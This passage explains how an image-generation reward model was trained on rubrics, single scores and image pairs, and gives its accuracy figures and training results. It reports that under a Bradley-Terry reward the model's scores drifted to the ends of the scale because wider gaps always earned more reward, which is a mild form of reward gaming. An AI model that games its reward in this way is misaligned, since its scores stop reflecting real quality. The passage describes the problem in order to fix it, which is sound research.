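A developer can also train the evaluator on pairs but have it score outputs one at a time. Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Think Before You Score* for systems that generate and edit images. Their reward model writes a rubric for each request, answers yes or no to each criterion, and gives the image a score from 0 to 10. In its instructions, 5 means partially usable and 8 means generally usable.

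The model was trained first on about 48,000 images with rubrics and scores, and then on about 4,000 pairs. When a reward based on the Bradley-Terry model was tried for the second stage, scores drifted towards the two ends of the scale, because a wider gap between the two images' scores always earned a higher reward. If a good image deserves 8 and a slightly worse one 7, this reward favours scores of 10 and 0.

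In their alternative, the reward model scores each of the two images eight times without seeing the other. An evaluation earns a point if its score is on the correct side of the other image's average by more than a small margin, and nothing otherwise. Once the scores are far enough apart, widening the gap earns nothing more.

| Accuracy of the reward model | Image generation (GenAI-T2I) | Image generation (MMRB2) | Image editing (MMRB2) |
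|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.9% | 59.4% | 30.9% |
| After training on rubrics and scores | 70.1% | 65.8% | 53.0% |
| After further training on pairs | 71.2% | 67.9% | 58.2% |

Most of the improvement came from the rubrics and scores, and the pairs added between one and five points. The two image-generation columns leave out ties. If a tie counts as half right, their final figures are 68.4 and 63.9 percent.

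Bai and colleagues give two reasons for using single scores to train the image generators. The first is that comparisons can be inconsistent. When they reversed the order of the images in each pair, Qwen3.5-9B changed its choice for 54.7 percent of pairs, and even the much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B did so for 25.5 percent. A generator trained on such verdicts could receive opposite signals about the same two images. The second is that comparisons require more evaluations. Scoring a group of 24 images takes 24 evaluations, but comparing every pair takes 276, or 552 in both orders. Comparing each image with only a few others takes fewer, but then its reward depends on which ones the developer picked.

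The single scores worked well as a training signal. BAGEL, an image generator, went from 75.6 to 81.4 on a test of long instructions. SenseNova-U1.5 improved from 4.30 to 4.52 on an editing benchmark, about the same as the 4.51 it reached with a reward model eight times larger. The team didn't train the same generators on pairwise verdicts, so the results don't show how much worse those would have worked.

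The generators learned through a group-relative method, which subtracts each group's average score. Four images that score 3.5, 3, 2.5 and 2 therefore produce the same training signals as four that score 9.5, 9, 8.5 and 8, although none of the first four counts as even partially usable on the reward model's scale. The developer can still see the difference in the scores before the subtraction.
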